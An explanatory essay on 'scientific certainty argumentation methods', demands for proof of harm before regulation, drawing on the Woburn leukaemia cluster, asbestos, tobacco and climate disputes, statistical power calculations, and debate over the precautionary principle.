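# Scientific certainty argumentation methods (SCAMs): demanding proof before regulation

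## How a demand for certainty can block regulation

A scientific certainty argumentation method, or SCAM, is an argument that government may not regulate a risk until science has proved the harm with certainty. The sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson coined the term in 2008, in their paper *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*. People on various sides of environmental and technological disputes had long called for "proof" before action. The sociologists accepted that some of these calls come from a misunderstanding of science, but they argued that others are a "clever and surprisingly effective political-economic tactic". Findings about risk are nearly always probabilistic, so an agency that must wait for certainty may wait for decades while a profitable and possibly dangerous activity continues. The sociologists drew on controversies that earlier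 work had documented, and they called their examination exploratory. Opponents of precaution complain in turn that regulators ask for proof of safety that nobody could supply, and in the debate over artificial intelligence each camp now asks the other for proof.

The more familiar explanation for a regulator's failure to regulate is "agency capture", in which an industry comes to control the body meant to supervise it. *SCAMming environmental policy*, a short article by Freudenburg on the same idea, takes its description of capture from a congressional report of the 1930s, which warned of agencies becoming "the servants rather than the governors" of industry. Freudenburg argued that an industry that merely wants to avoid rules doesn't need to control the agency if it can stop it from acting. This holds only if the industry's whole aim is to be left alone. According to the Tobin Project's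 summary, critics of capture also worry that a firm can use a regulator's powers against its rivals and keep new ones out of the market, which it can't do just by delaying regulation.

### From "maybe" to "no"

Freudenburg began with two announcements that US federal bodies made on consecutive days in December 2004. On the 21st, a task force on importing prescription drugs from Canada reported that it "could not be sure" the drugs would be safe, and recommended that the practice stay illegal. On the 22nd, the Forest Service decided it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, and dropped its requirement for environmental impact statements in forest plans. Both bodies were uncertain about harm, but the task force used this to justify keeping a restriction and the Forest Service used it to justify removing one.

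What differed was the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A SCAM puts that burden on whoever wants to regulate and then adds an extreme standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on a claim. Laid out in steps, the argument of the 2008 paper and the shorter article runs like this:

1. Science can refute a hypothesis but rarely, if ever, proves one.
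2. A study of a suspected hazard can end in "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the great majority end in "maybe".
3. An agency that may act only on proof has to treat "maybe" exactly as it would treat "no".
4. While the agency does nothing, the activity continues.

The side that opposes regulation therefore wins every inconclusive round, whether or not the activity does any harm.

A sceptic would probably question the second step. Single studies may tend to end in "maybe", but a body of studies can establish much more. Few people now dispute that inhaled asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. In a case like that, the demand for certainty delays regulation but doesn't block it permanently, and what matters is how long the delay lasts and who falls ill during it. The third step seems to me to involve no science, because how an agency should treat a "maybe" depends on who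 ought to bear the risk of a mistake, which further studies can't settle.

### Two ways of being wrong

*Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard statistical terms for mistaken conclusions. It is written for American health departments that get reports of too much cancer in one place. The investigator starts from a null hypothesis, here that the local cancer rate is the same as the rate in some larger reference population. A false positive (Type I error) means concluding that the rates differ when they don't. A false negative (Type II error) means finding no difference when there is one. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, so a study with 80% power misses such an effect 20% of the time.

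By convention, investigators call a result "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time, and they aim for 80% power. A study that meets both targets still has a 20% chance of missing the harm it was designed to find, four times its 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is no harm. The limit on false alarms is stricter because each one costs money and frightens people, and a health department that tests a hundred ordinary towns at the 5% level should still expect about five.

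An investigator can always hold false positives to 5%, but can't always reach the target for power. Power depends on the size of the effect and the number of people in the study, which in a community investigation is limited to the number who live there. Foster and colleagues point out that a stricter significance threshold also lowers power. Demanding more certainty that a harm is real, without collecting more data, therefore makes a study more likely to miss real harms.

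### Woburn

Woburn, Massachusetts, is an old tanning and chemical town near Boston with about 35,000 people. In May 1979, two of its drinking-water wells, G and H, closed because they were contaminated with organic chemicals. That October, a local clergyman, Bruce Young, reported identifying ten cases of childhood leukaemia in one part of town over 15 years, and a Boston blood specialist had seen six young patients from one six-block area. The state health department and the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) investigated.

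Investigators found twelve cases of childhood leukaemia in Woburn between 1969 and 1979. CDC's *Cancer in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1981) gives the number expected from national rates as 5.3. The usual tool for judging such a gap is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. For an expected count of λ, the probability of exactly k cases is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. With an expected count of 5.3, the probability of twelve or more cases is about 0.8%. (The CDC figure is slightly lower, 0.58%.) Both figures are far below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the excess was significant. Half of the cases came from one census tract in the east of the town, where 0.8 were expected.

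The investigation did not establish a cause. Interviewers questioned the parents of each sick child and of two healthy children matched for age and sex, and found nothing that distinguished the groups. The wells had mainly served the eastern part of town, which was consistent with the suspicion that the water was responsible, but there was no information on what the water had contained before May 1979. In their report for the state, *Woburn Cancer Incidence and Environmental Hazards 1969–1978*, Parker and Rosen (1981) concluded that their findings "neither supported nor refuted" the idea that contaminated water was the cause.

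Later work added evidence but did not settle the question. According to *Spatial Analysis in Public Health*, Lagakos and colleagues found that leukaemia and several other disorders rose significantly with estimated exposure to the well water, but other statisticians objected that the team had run many tests and might have missed confounding factors. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) used a model of the town's pipes to estimate how much of the well water had reached each family's home. For exposure while the mother was pregnant, the odds ratio (the odds of exposure among the sick children divided by the odds among the healthy ones) was 8.33. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, a range that includes both a slight protective effect and a very large increase in risk. Risk also rose significantly with the amount of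 contaminated water. But Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, quote the same research as finding no link with the child's own exposure between birth and diagnosis. The outside reviewers thought the draft had stated its conclusions too strongly for so few cases.

Eighteen years after the wells closed, the state could still say only that the water might have caused leukaemia, although its findings were fairly worrying. The wells had closed because the water was contaminated. If the rules had required proof that the water caused leukaemia, the wells could have kept pumping throughout these studies.

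Woburn also shows why a significant result deserves some suspicion. People noticed the cases first, and investigators then drew a boundary around them and calculated the odds, which can make a chance cluster look significant. Coory, Wills and Barnett (2009), in *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster*, worked through an Australian example with twelve leukaemia cases against 3.49 expected. The excess alone had a p-value of 0.00056 (the p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if only chance is at work). If any of about 50 cities with a similar factory could have reported a cluster, the p-value rises to 0.028. If any of Australia's 647 other local government areas could have, it rises to 0.304 and is no longer significant. No fact determines which p-value is right. If any of seven comparable towns could have raised the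 alarm, the same correction to Woburn's 0.8% means the town-wide excess is no longer significant.

Most investigations of suspected cancer clusters do not confirm an increase. Goodman and colleagues reviewed 428 American investigations since 1990, covering 567 cancers of concern. The investigators confirmed an increase for 72 of them (13%), linked three to a suspected exposure with varying confidence, and found one clear cause. Schulte, Ehrenberg and Singal (1987), in *Investigation of occupational cancer clusters*, reviewed 61 federal workplace investigations and found that most involved five or fewer cases and had no plausible occupational cause. A regulator who acted on every reported cluster would mostly be responding to false alarms. Still, the 13% is hard to interpret, because "confirmed" generally meant statistically significant, and a real increase in a small community often does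 not reach significance.

### A town with one expected case

Suppose a town is small enough that normal rates predict one case of some cancer over ten years. A factory opens and residents worry. How many cases would be statistically significant at the 5% level?

Three cases are not enough, because chance alone produces three or more about 8% of the time. Four or more occur by chance about 1.9% of the time, so the threshold is four. If the factory has doubled the risk, the expected number of cases is two, and the study will find fewer than four, missing the doubling, about 86% of the time. It would miss a tripling about 65% of the time.

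Size makes the difference, as the same calculation for larger communities shows:

| Expected cases at normal rates | Cases needed for significance | Chance of missing a true doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 86% |
| 5.3 (Woburn) | 10 | 39% |
| 10 | 16 | 16% |

Only the last of these reaches the conventional 80% power, and it requires a town ten times the size of the first. If the standard is tightened to the 1% level, the small town needs five cases for a statistically significant result, and the chance of missing a doubling rises to about 95%.

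If the town records two cases, the average result when the risk has doubled, the investigator will correctly report no significant increase. But the exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the data are consistent with anything from about a quarter of the normal risk to about seven times that risk. A factory owner would be wrong to cite the report as evidence of safety, and a council that has promised to act only on a significant result will in effect do nothing. Foster and colleagues tell health departments that significance "should not be the deciding factor" in whether to look further, and suggest calculating a study's power when the population is too small to choose a proper sample.

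### What a SCAM is not

A SCAM resembles the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is safe because nobody has shown that it is harmful. In the small town, that is plainly a bad inference. But someone making a SCAM needn't claim that the factory is safe. They can agree that it might be dangerous and insist only that the council has no right to act yet.

Manufacturing doubt differs from a SCAM in that it means producing or publicising contrary science, for instance by paying for studies that cast doubt on a hazard. Ceccarelli (2010), in *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, a survey of scholarship on the subject, discusses SCAMs alongside the epidemiologist David Michaels's work on "manufacturing uncertainty". She argues that both approaches focus too narrowly on uncertainty and neglect how campaigners appeal to fairness, balance and open-mindedness to create the appearance of a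 live scientific debate. She has a point about the campaigns, but a SCAM can work without paid scientists or any dispute over the data, since everyone may agree that the science is genuinely uncertain. In practice the two are often combined, because new doubt makes a demand for certainty easier to defend, and the term SCAM has broadened accordingly. *Reexamining Climate Change Debates* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2013) applied it to climate change, a subject on which scientists already largely agreed.

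Ordinary requests for evidence are fair, and without them a regulator would pursue every cluster in the country. In the state report on Woburn, for example, Parker and Rosen asked for leukaemia figures from the 1950s and 1960s. They explained that if the rate in east Woburn had risen only after the wells came into use, that would support the case against the water. People could obtain that evidence, and it would have changed the argument.

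### Four questions

The four questions below suggest a way to tell such a request from a SCAM. They are inferred from the reasoning in the 2008 paper by Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson, which does not list them itself.

*Is the standard stated and reachable?* A demand for "certainty" doesn't specify what finding would satisfy the person asking. A demand for a statistically significant excess sounds more precise, but it is nearly impossible to meet in the town with one expected case, so the answer should include the power of the available study.

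A demand for more evidence is more credible when the person making it supports gathering that evidence. Investigators in Woburn got stuck because they lacked old water measurements. Someone who wants to know whether a factory is dangerous will want such measurements taken, so a company that points to gaps in the data while fighting monitoring should explain its opposition.

One way to test a demand for certainty is to ask whether it also applies to claims of safety. If science cannot prove harm with certainty, it cannot prove safety with certainty either. A change in the speaker's own standard is also revealing. According to Ceccarelli, Thabo Mbeki argued before becoming president of South Africa that it was unethical to withhold even unproven drugs until all uncertainty was gone. As president, he refused to distribute HIV drugs because of supposed scientific uncertainty about the cause of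 AIDS.

A SCAM leaves out the harm that delay could cause. Waiting a year for better data may be sensible if exposure has already stopped, as it had in Woburn, but reckless if exposure is continuing.

None of the four concerns motive. This differs slightly from the 2008 paper, which uses the name for the tactic and distinguishes it from simple misunderstanding. Motives are hard to establish without leaked memos, and the acronym encourages people to assume fraud where there may be none. It seems better to identify a SCAM by the standard of proof it demands and its effect. A councillor in the small town may sincerely believe that good government means waiting for a significant result, and may never have heard of statistical power, but the factory remains unregulated either way.

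## Evidence from asbestos, tobacco, climate and other cases

In *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson applied their idea that demanding certainty can delay regulation to six disputes. They chose what they called "tough" cases, in which the evidence of harm was strong, and did not claim that these were typical. If the tactic works in such cases, it should work even better where the evidence is weak. There are enough court opinions and company documents on asbestos, tobacco and climate change for readers to check how well the idea fits.

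### Asbestos

According to the sociologists, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years and $10 million studying asbestos, compiled a 100,000-page record and banned about 94% of asbestos uses, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991. (Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) quotes a senator who put the record at 45,000 pages.) Scientists had widely agreed since the 1960s that asbestos causes cancer, so this looks like a clear case in which no amount of proof was enough.

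In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos dust can cause mesothelioma, lung cancer and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). When the companies argued that some fibres were less dangerous than others, the court left that question to EPA. The law required "substantial evidence", which the judges defined as "something less than the weight of the evidence", a standard far below certainty.

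EPA lost mainly because it had compared a ban only with no new rules, and had not calculated how many lives labels or stricter workplace controls would save. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the agency had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. The court held that EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, and that it could ban a product only after showing that no milder option would be adequate.

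The judges next considered costs. EPA expected the rule to save 148 lives (202 without discounting later benefits) for $450–800 million, or roughly $3–5.4 million per life using the lower figure. Some individual bans would cost far more per life saved. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128–227 million, and banning asbestos shingles would save a third of a life for $23–34 million. EPA answered that the rule would save more lives after 2000, when its calculation stopped, but the judges refused to let uncounted benefits justify the rule at any cost. They also objected that EPA had waited until after the hearings to reveal a method of estimating exposure that accounted for almost 80% of the expected benefits for gaskets.

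The opinion does come close to a SCAM in its treatment of substitutes. EPA had said that it should not delay action on a known hazard until the risks of every replacement were fully quantified. The judges replied that the agency could not assure them that workplaces would become safer. Still, they did not ask EPA to test every substitute, only to respond to credible evidence of danger, and some such evidence existed. Engineers commissioned by EPA could not say whether asbestos-free brakes would be safe, and the court was especially worried about older cars designed for asbestos brakes. EPA also conceded that making PVC pipe might carry a cancer risk similar to that of making asbestos pipe.

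The asbestos ban failed mostly on costs and alternatives, so more proof that asbestos causes cancer would not have saved it. Having to rule out every milder option can delay an agency for years, much like having to wait for certainty, but the unresolved question is whether a milder rule would be enough rather than whether the substance is harmful.

Rothschild argues from EPA's internal files that the agency could have met the court's test. Its officials ignored risks to the general population, left out known illnesses and assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure. They then refused to put a monetary value on the lives they had counted. She also disputes the ten-year study and attributes most of the delay to the White House budget office, which held up the ban after heavy lobbying by the asbestos industry and made EPA refer the matter to the workplace safety regulator.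 This ordinary political obstruction required no argument about scientific certainty.

After 1991 EPA stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under this part of the Act until Congress changed the law in 2016. The agency must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which it weighs only when choosing how to control the risk. *EPA Announces Ban on Chrysotile Asbestos* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says Congress also meant to delete the "paralyzing" least-burdensome test. The first rule under the new process prohibited the continuing uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported (EPA, *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos*, 2024).

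EPA's second asbestos ban is in force. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes how it phases out chrysotile in chlorine manufacture, sheet gaskets, oilfield brake blocks and replacement car brakes, over periods of months to years. It does not cover asbestos left over from earlier uses. The agency began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but stopped that July. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first ban, dismissed every challenge to the second because no challenger had properly shown that the rule injured it. The judges did not examine EPA's evidence. In September, another panel of the court had vacated what the November opinion calls a similar rule, on the solvent methylene chloride, so the asbestos ban might not have survived a ruling on its merits. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones,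 2026) reports that the vacated rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses.

### Tobacco

The tobacco industry's own papers fit the theory much better. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. S. J. Green, a former research director at its parent company, British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay and usually the first reaction of the guilty". David Michaels, writing in Nieman Reports, says that for 50 years the companies employed scientists who would assert, sometimes under oath, that there was no conclusive evidence that cigarettes caused lung cancer. They went through each study and pointed out its flaws.

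Green's remark is close to an insider's definition of a SCAM. It is evidence of what the companies intended, but not of what they achieved. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets in 1965 and voted in 1970 to ban cigarette advertising on radio and television, while the industry was still disputing the science. When the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, the companies sued, and they won in the Supreme Court in 2000. The majority agreed that the agency had amply demonstrated the danger, but ruled that Congress had never given it power over tobacco. Congress did not grant that power until 2009, so for that part of the delay, at least, the legal obstacle was the agency's lack of authority rather than doubt about the harm.

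Michaels describes the same methods in other industries. After researchers found blood disorders in workers whose benzene exposure was within the legal limit, the American Petroleum Institute raised more than $20 million for its own study. According to internal documents, the institute expected the study to "establish" that the current limits created no significant risk, which makes its funding of the research weaker evidence of good faith.

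### Climate

In a strategy memo that became public in 2003, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised his clients that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on global warming, and that voters would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. Nieman Reports also describes how Philip Cooney, a former oil-industry lobbyist who became chief of staff of the White House environmental council, edited a federal climate report to magnify the uncertainty. After leaving the White House, he went to work for ExxonMobil.

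It is harder to say how much this emphasis on uncertainty affected policy. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, he cited incomplete scientific knowledge, but also the cost to the American economy and the exemption of China and India. The Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the economy, objections that senators could hold without doubting the science.

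Later research showed what ExxonMobil knew about climate change. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the scoring method. On average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and they were as good as those of independent scientists. An earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), examined what the company told different audiences. About 80% of its internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people. Only 12% of its newspaper advertorials did so, and 81% of them expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that the study mixed Exxon's research with advertisements by Mobil, a separate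 company until 1999. Supran and Oreskes then enlarged their sample and concluded in 2020 that Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil had all misled the public.

Freudenburg and Muselli described a possible effect on the science itself, which they named the Asymmetry of Scientific Challenge. If critics attack findings of serious harm much harder than findings of little harm, the alarming results must pass a stricter test, and the official consensus will tend to understate the problem. New findings should then mostly turn out worse than expected, whereas they should mostly turn out milder if the consensus exaggerates. In a 2010 paper, they counted new findings reported in four American newspapers, and those that were worse than expected outnumbered the milder ones by more than twenty to one. They chose newspapers with a record of playing up disputes over climate science, which makes the result more impressive.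 But editors also like alarming news, and a count of newspaper stories can't separate that preference from a real tendency in the science.

### Pesticides, petrol and an Australian statute

The other three cases are about who has to produce the evidence. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress told EPA to add a tenfold safety margin for children when setting limits on pesticide residues, unless reliable data showed that a different margin would be safe. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a smaller margin. Farm and pesticide groups then urged EPA to wait for "sound science" before applying the margin, which would have moved much of the burden back to EPA.

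Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and the Surgeon General called a conference the following May. In January 1926 his expert committee reported that it saw no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel. It warned that longer experience might show otherwise and recommended more research, most of which industry then funded. The federal phase-out began only in the 1970s.

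Under several Australian statutes, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The sociologists object that courts turned this rule into a demand for evidence. The courts' position looks more reasonable in light of a later case, *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), in which residents opposed a mobile-phone mast, fearing its radiation. The New South Wales court required evidence that the threat was real before it would apply the rule, found none, and allowed the mast. Some threshold of this kind seems unavoidable, since people can imagine a threat from almost anything.

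### The missing comparison

All six disputes interested the sociologists because the demand for certainty seemed to work. Such a collection can't show how often it works, because it leaves out the failures, which are easy to find. For example, when EPA ordered a reduction of lead in petrol, the manufacturer Ethyl Corporation argued that the agency had not proved harm from exhaust fumes. A federal appeals court rejected the argument by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), saying that under a precautionary law it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

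The beryllium case is closer to a controlled comparison. The metal is essential for nuclear weapons, and breathing tiny amounts of it can cause a fatal lung disease. In the late 1990s, two federal agencies set out to tighten the same 50-year-old exposure limit, the Department of Energy for weapons workers and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for everyone else. The industry's hired consultants conceded that the old limit did not protect workers but called for more research before setting a new one. The energy department cut its limit to a tenth of the old level anyway. OSHA dropped the subject after the Bush administration took office in 2001 and did not adopt a comparable limit until 2017. Michaels, who tells most of this story in Nieman Reports, is not a neutral source, since he was the official responsible for safety at the energy department. Even so, both agencies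 faced the same science and the same industry argument, and they differed in who was in charge and how much those people wanted a rule.

The 2008 paper does not estimate how much delay the argument caused, and the asbestos case suggests why that would be difficult. Forty-five years passed between EPA's first notice in 1979 and the 2024 ban. The budget office, the wording of the Act, the agency's poor cost estimates and its retreat after 1991 each contributed to the delay. Without the demand for certainty, the ban might have come a decade sooner or at nearly the same time.

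### Experiments on scientific dissent

Experiments can test whether news of disagreement among scientists, by itself, makes people less willing to support regulation. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Aklin and Urpelainen gave Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even reports of modest dissent reduced support for action.

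In *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues asked 2,167 Americans what share of climate scientists believe that people are causing global warming, then asked again after showing them various messages. A statement that 97% agree raised the average estimate by about 20 percentage points. A petition claiming that thousands of scientists dissented lowered it by about 9 points. When people saw both, their average estimate barely changed, so the petition cancelled nearly all of the true figure's effect.

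The link between beliefs about scientists and support for policy looks weaker. Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested messages about the consensus on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The messages corrected people's estimates of agreement and made them slightly more worried, but did not directly increase support for public action. These studies also measure responses minutes after people read a short text, whereas a real campaign may run for decades. They test how publicised doubt affects ordinary people, but a company making a SCAM is usually addressing a regulator or a judge, and surveys of the public don't show how regulators and judges respond.

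### Values in scientific dress

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2004) argues that nature is complicated enough for every side of a dispute to find sound facts that support it. His explanation does not depend on anyone using uncertainty as a tactic. Climate change, for example, involves energy, farming, biodiversity, public health and economic development. Each field has its own experts, whose ways of looking at the problem tend to go with particular values. What people call uncertainty is often a failure of these bodies of knowledge to fit together, and more research adds facts and makes the dispute worse.

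Sarewitz compares these disputes to the 2000 presidential election in Florida. The official margin was 537 votes, and more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show too many votes or none. Finding the correct total required only addition, yet a newspaper's unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots one accepted. Courts ended the matter in 36 days through a procedure that most people regarded as legitimate, without establishing the true count. Sarewitz thinks environmental disputes need the same treatment, because science can't help much until the argument over values is settled politically. He also points out that the habit is not confined to one party. Conservatives tended to say that the science was good enough to build a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and liberals that it was good enough to cut greenhouse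 gases.

Sarewitz agrees with the SCAM account that further studies often won't end a dispute, but disagrees about why. The asbestos ruling supports his view, because whether $43 million is too much to pay to save one life is not a scientific question. The Exxon research counts against it. The company's scientists and outside scientists made much the same forecasts, so the doubt in its advertisements did not come from rival disciplines studying different parts of nature. Naomi Oreskes, who later co-wrote the Exxon studies, took a middle position in the same journal issue as Sarewitz. She argued that science does not provide proof but can provide a robust expert consensus, which people can accept while arguing about values. Both explanations may apply to the same dispute, because a firm that mainly objects to the cost of a rule has good reason to question the evidence instead, which sounds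 better than complaining about the expense.

### Identifying bad faith

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to any attempt to identify illegitimate dissent. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argue that none of the proposed tests, such as bad motives, links to industry or a refusal to follow scientific norms, reliably separates harmful dissent from useful dissent, because a scientist on a company's payroll may be right and an honest one may be stubborn and wrong. Efforts to discredit or silence harmful dissenters will therefore catch some useful ones and frighten others into keeping quiet. They also think that focusing on dissent hides the disagreements over values that often drive opposition to a policy, a view close to Sarewitz's.

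The tobacco industry's internal documents show that bad faith is sometimes provable. But they came out through lawsuits and leaks, decades after regulators could have used them, so this kind of evidence doesn't help much while a dispute is still going on.

In 2015, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test for harmful dissent that does not consider motive. Dissent is harmful when it breaks established research standards, wrongly rejecting the finding of harm would have severe consequences, and the dissenters protect producers from risk by leaving the public to bear it. De Melo-Martín and Intemann reply that experts often disagree about what the standards are and whether anyone has broken them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep bad research out of a debate, but it matters less for SCAMs, because a regulator can refuse an impossible standard of proof and still read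 every study the objectors submit. The energy department did this with beryllium. It took testimony from the industry's scientists, agreed that more research would be desirable, and decided it already knew enough to protect the workers.

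## The charge that precaution is overused

Critics of precaution say that regulators restrict products on suspicion and then expect makers to prove a degree of safety that no study could establish. They object to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting when science is uncertain. The principle first appeared in German law in the 1970s, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) it still has no universally accepted definition. The criticism is much more damaging to some versions than to others.

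### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This does little more than reject a SCAM, since it requires governments to stop using uncertainty as an excuse but doesn't require them to act.

The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, drops the restriction to serious or irreversible damage and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The weight of that burden depends on what the proponent must show, and some advocates have set the standard very high. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told Congress in 2002 that the principle would stop a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that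 the damage will not occur".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), quotes many such statements and borrows a classification from fellow legal scholar Richard Stewart. Stewart's "nonpreclusion" version of the precautionary principle is the Rio idea that uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation. The "margin of safety" version keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The "best available technology" version requires firms to install the best controls unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk, and the "prohibitory" version bars them from going ahead until they have shown that.

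### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein accepts the weak version. He calls it a truism, though a useful one against people who demand unambiguous evidence. (In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.) His complaint about the strong version is that nobody can obey it:

1. The strong version forbids any step that carries a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, unless someone shows that the step is safe.
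2. Leaving a suspected hazard alone carries such a risk.
3. Regulating the hazard also carries such a risk.
4. The strong version therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. A rule can deprive people of benefits. Slow drug approval, for example, keeps out dangerous medicines but also delays good ones. A rule can also push people towards something worse. In 2001 the US government was considering cutting the arsenic limit for drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The head of the EPA worried that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people to dig private wells, where the water might contain more arsenic.

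An advocate of strong precaution might instead reject the first premise and say that the principle applies to the factory, not to the agency that regulates it. Sachs (2011), a law professor who defends the strong version, uses the Toxic Substances Control Act to argue that the principle is no "vague abstraction". A chemicals law can state which party must produce evidence and when, and officials can follow such a law without contradiction. Sunstein answers that the principle then seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. He says this happens because people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, trust nature more than technology, fear whatever comes easily to mind, and neglect probabilities and the side effects of rules. These habits would help explain why Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef and the United States about mad cow disease.

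The argument is sound against treating the strong principle as a complete guide to policy, because the principle offers no way to choose between two plausible risks. But the risks of regulating are not always comparable to the risks of doing nothing. A tighter limit on beryllium dust doesn't obviously expose anyone to a danger as serious as fatal lung disease, so an official could follow quite a strong principle there and still be able to act.

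Some versions avoid the paralysis but have other drawbacks. The Rio version never requires action, so its requirements can't conflict, but it gives almost no guidance. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 2000, regulators should keep measures proportionate and examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. This removes the automatic preference for precaution and comes close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, although the Commission still ranks health above economic considerations. A ban-until-tested rule for a single class of products, such as new drugs, is easy enough to follow, but it may not protect health overall because it doesn't account for patients who get worse while they wait.

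### Proof of safety

While a SCAM makes an agency treat possible harm as no harm, a demand for proof of safety makes it treat possible harm as actual harm, so opponents of the activity prevail whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Sunstein describes the result as "a burden of proof that cannot be met", and the sociologists say the same about proof of harm.

Suppose that n people use a product and none suffers a particular injury. The highest risk p still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 users without an injury, the risk could still be one in 1,000. Ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about three million users, and no number of users can rule out all risk. Ruling out a risk of a common disease is harder still, because some users would have fallen ill anyway. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle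 and false alarms* (2013), mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

The two demands do affect research differently. A manufacturer usually knows its product best and can pay for tests, so giving it the burden of proof tends to produce evidence, whereas a SCAM rewards a company for not looking for harm. This is a good reason to require companies to test, but not to demand proof they can't possibly provide. A regulator can specify which tests it wants and what results would be good enough, whether the product is a pesticide or an AI system.

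### Counting false alarms

If regulators overuse precaution, there should be many cases in which they acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner looked for them on behalf of the European Environment Agency. They gathered 88 alleged examples, mostly from books by critics of regulation, and checked each against scientific reviews. Their full list divides as follows:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
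|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| One risk traded against another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a blight that did little damage. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced".

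The count does discredit many well-known complaints about over-regulation, including those about the hole in the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But the list contains only cases that somebody had complained about, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of precautionary regulation. Hansen and Tickner call something a false alarm only if regulators acted and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger was absent. This is a reasonable test for an established false alarm, but it leaves 32 cases undecided. If regulators had acted in a quarter of those and the products turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would triple.

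The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, attacked the "real risk" category in an earlier version of the review. He argued that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes, and that even a nonexistent risk could therefore count as real.

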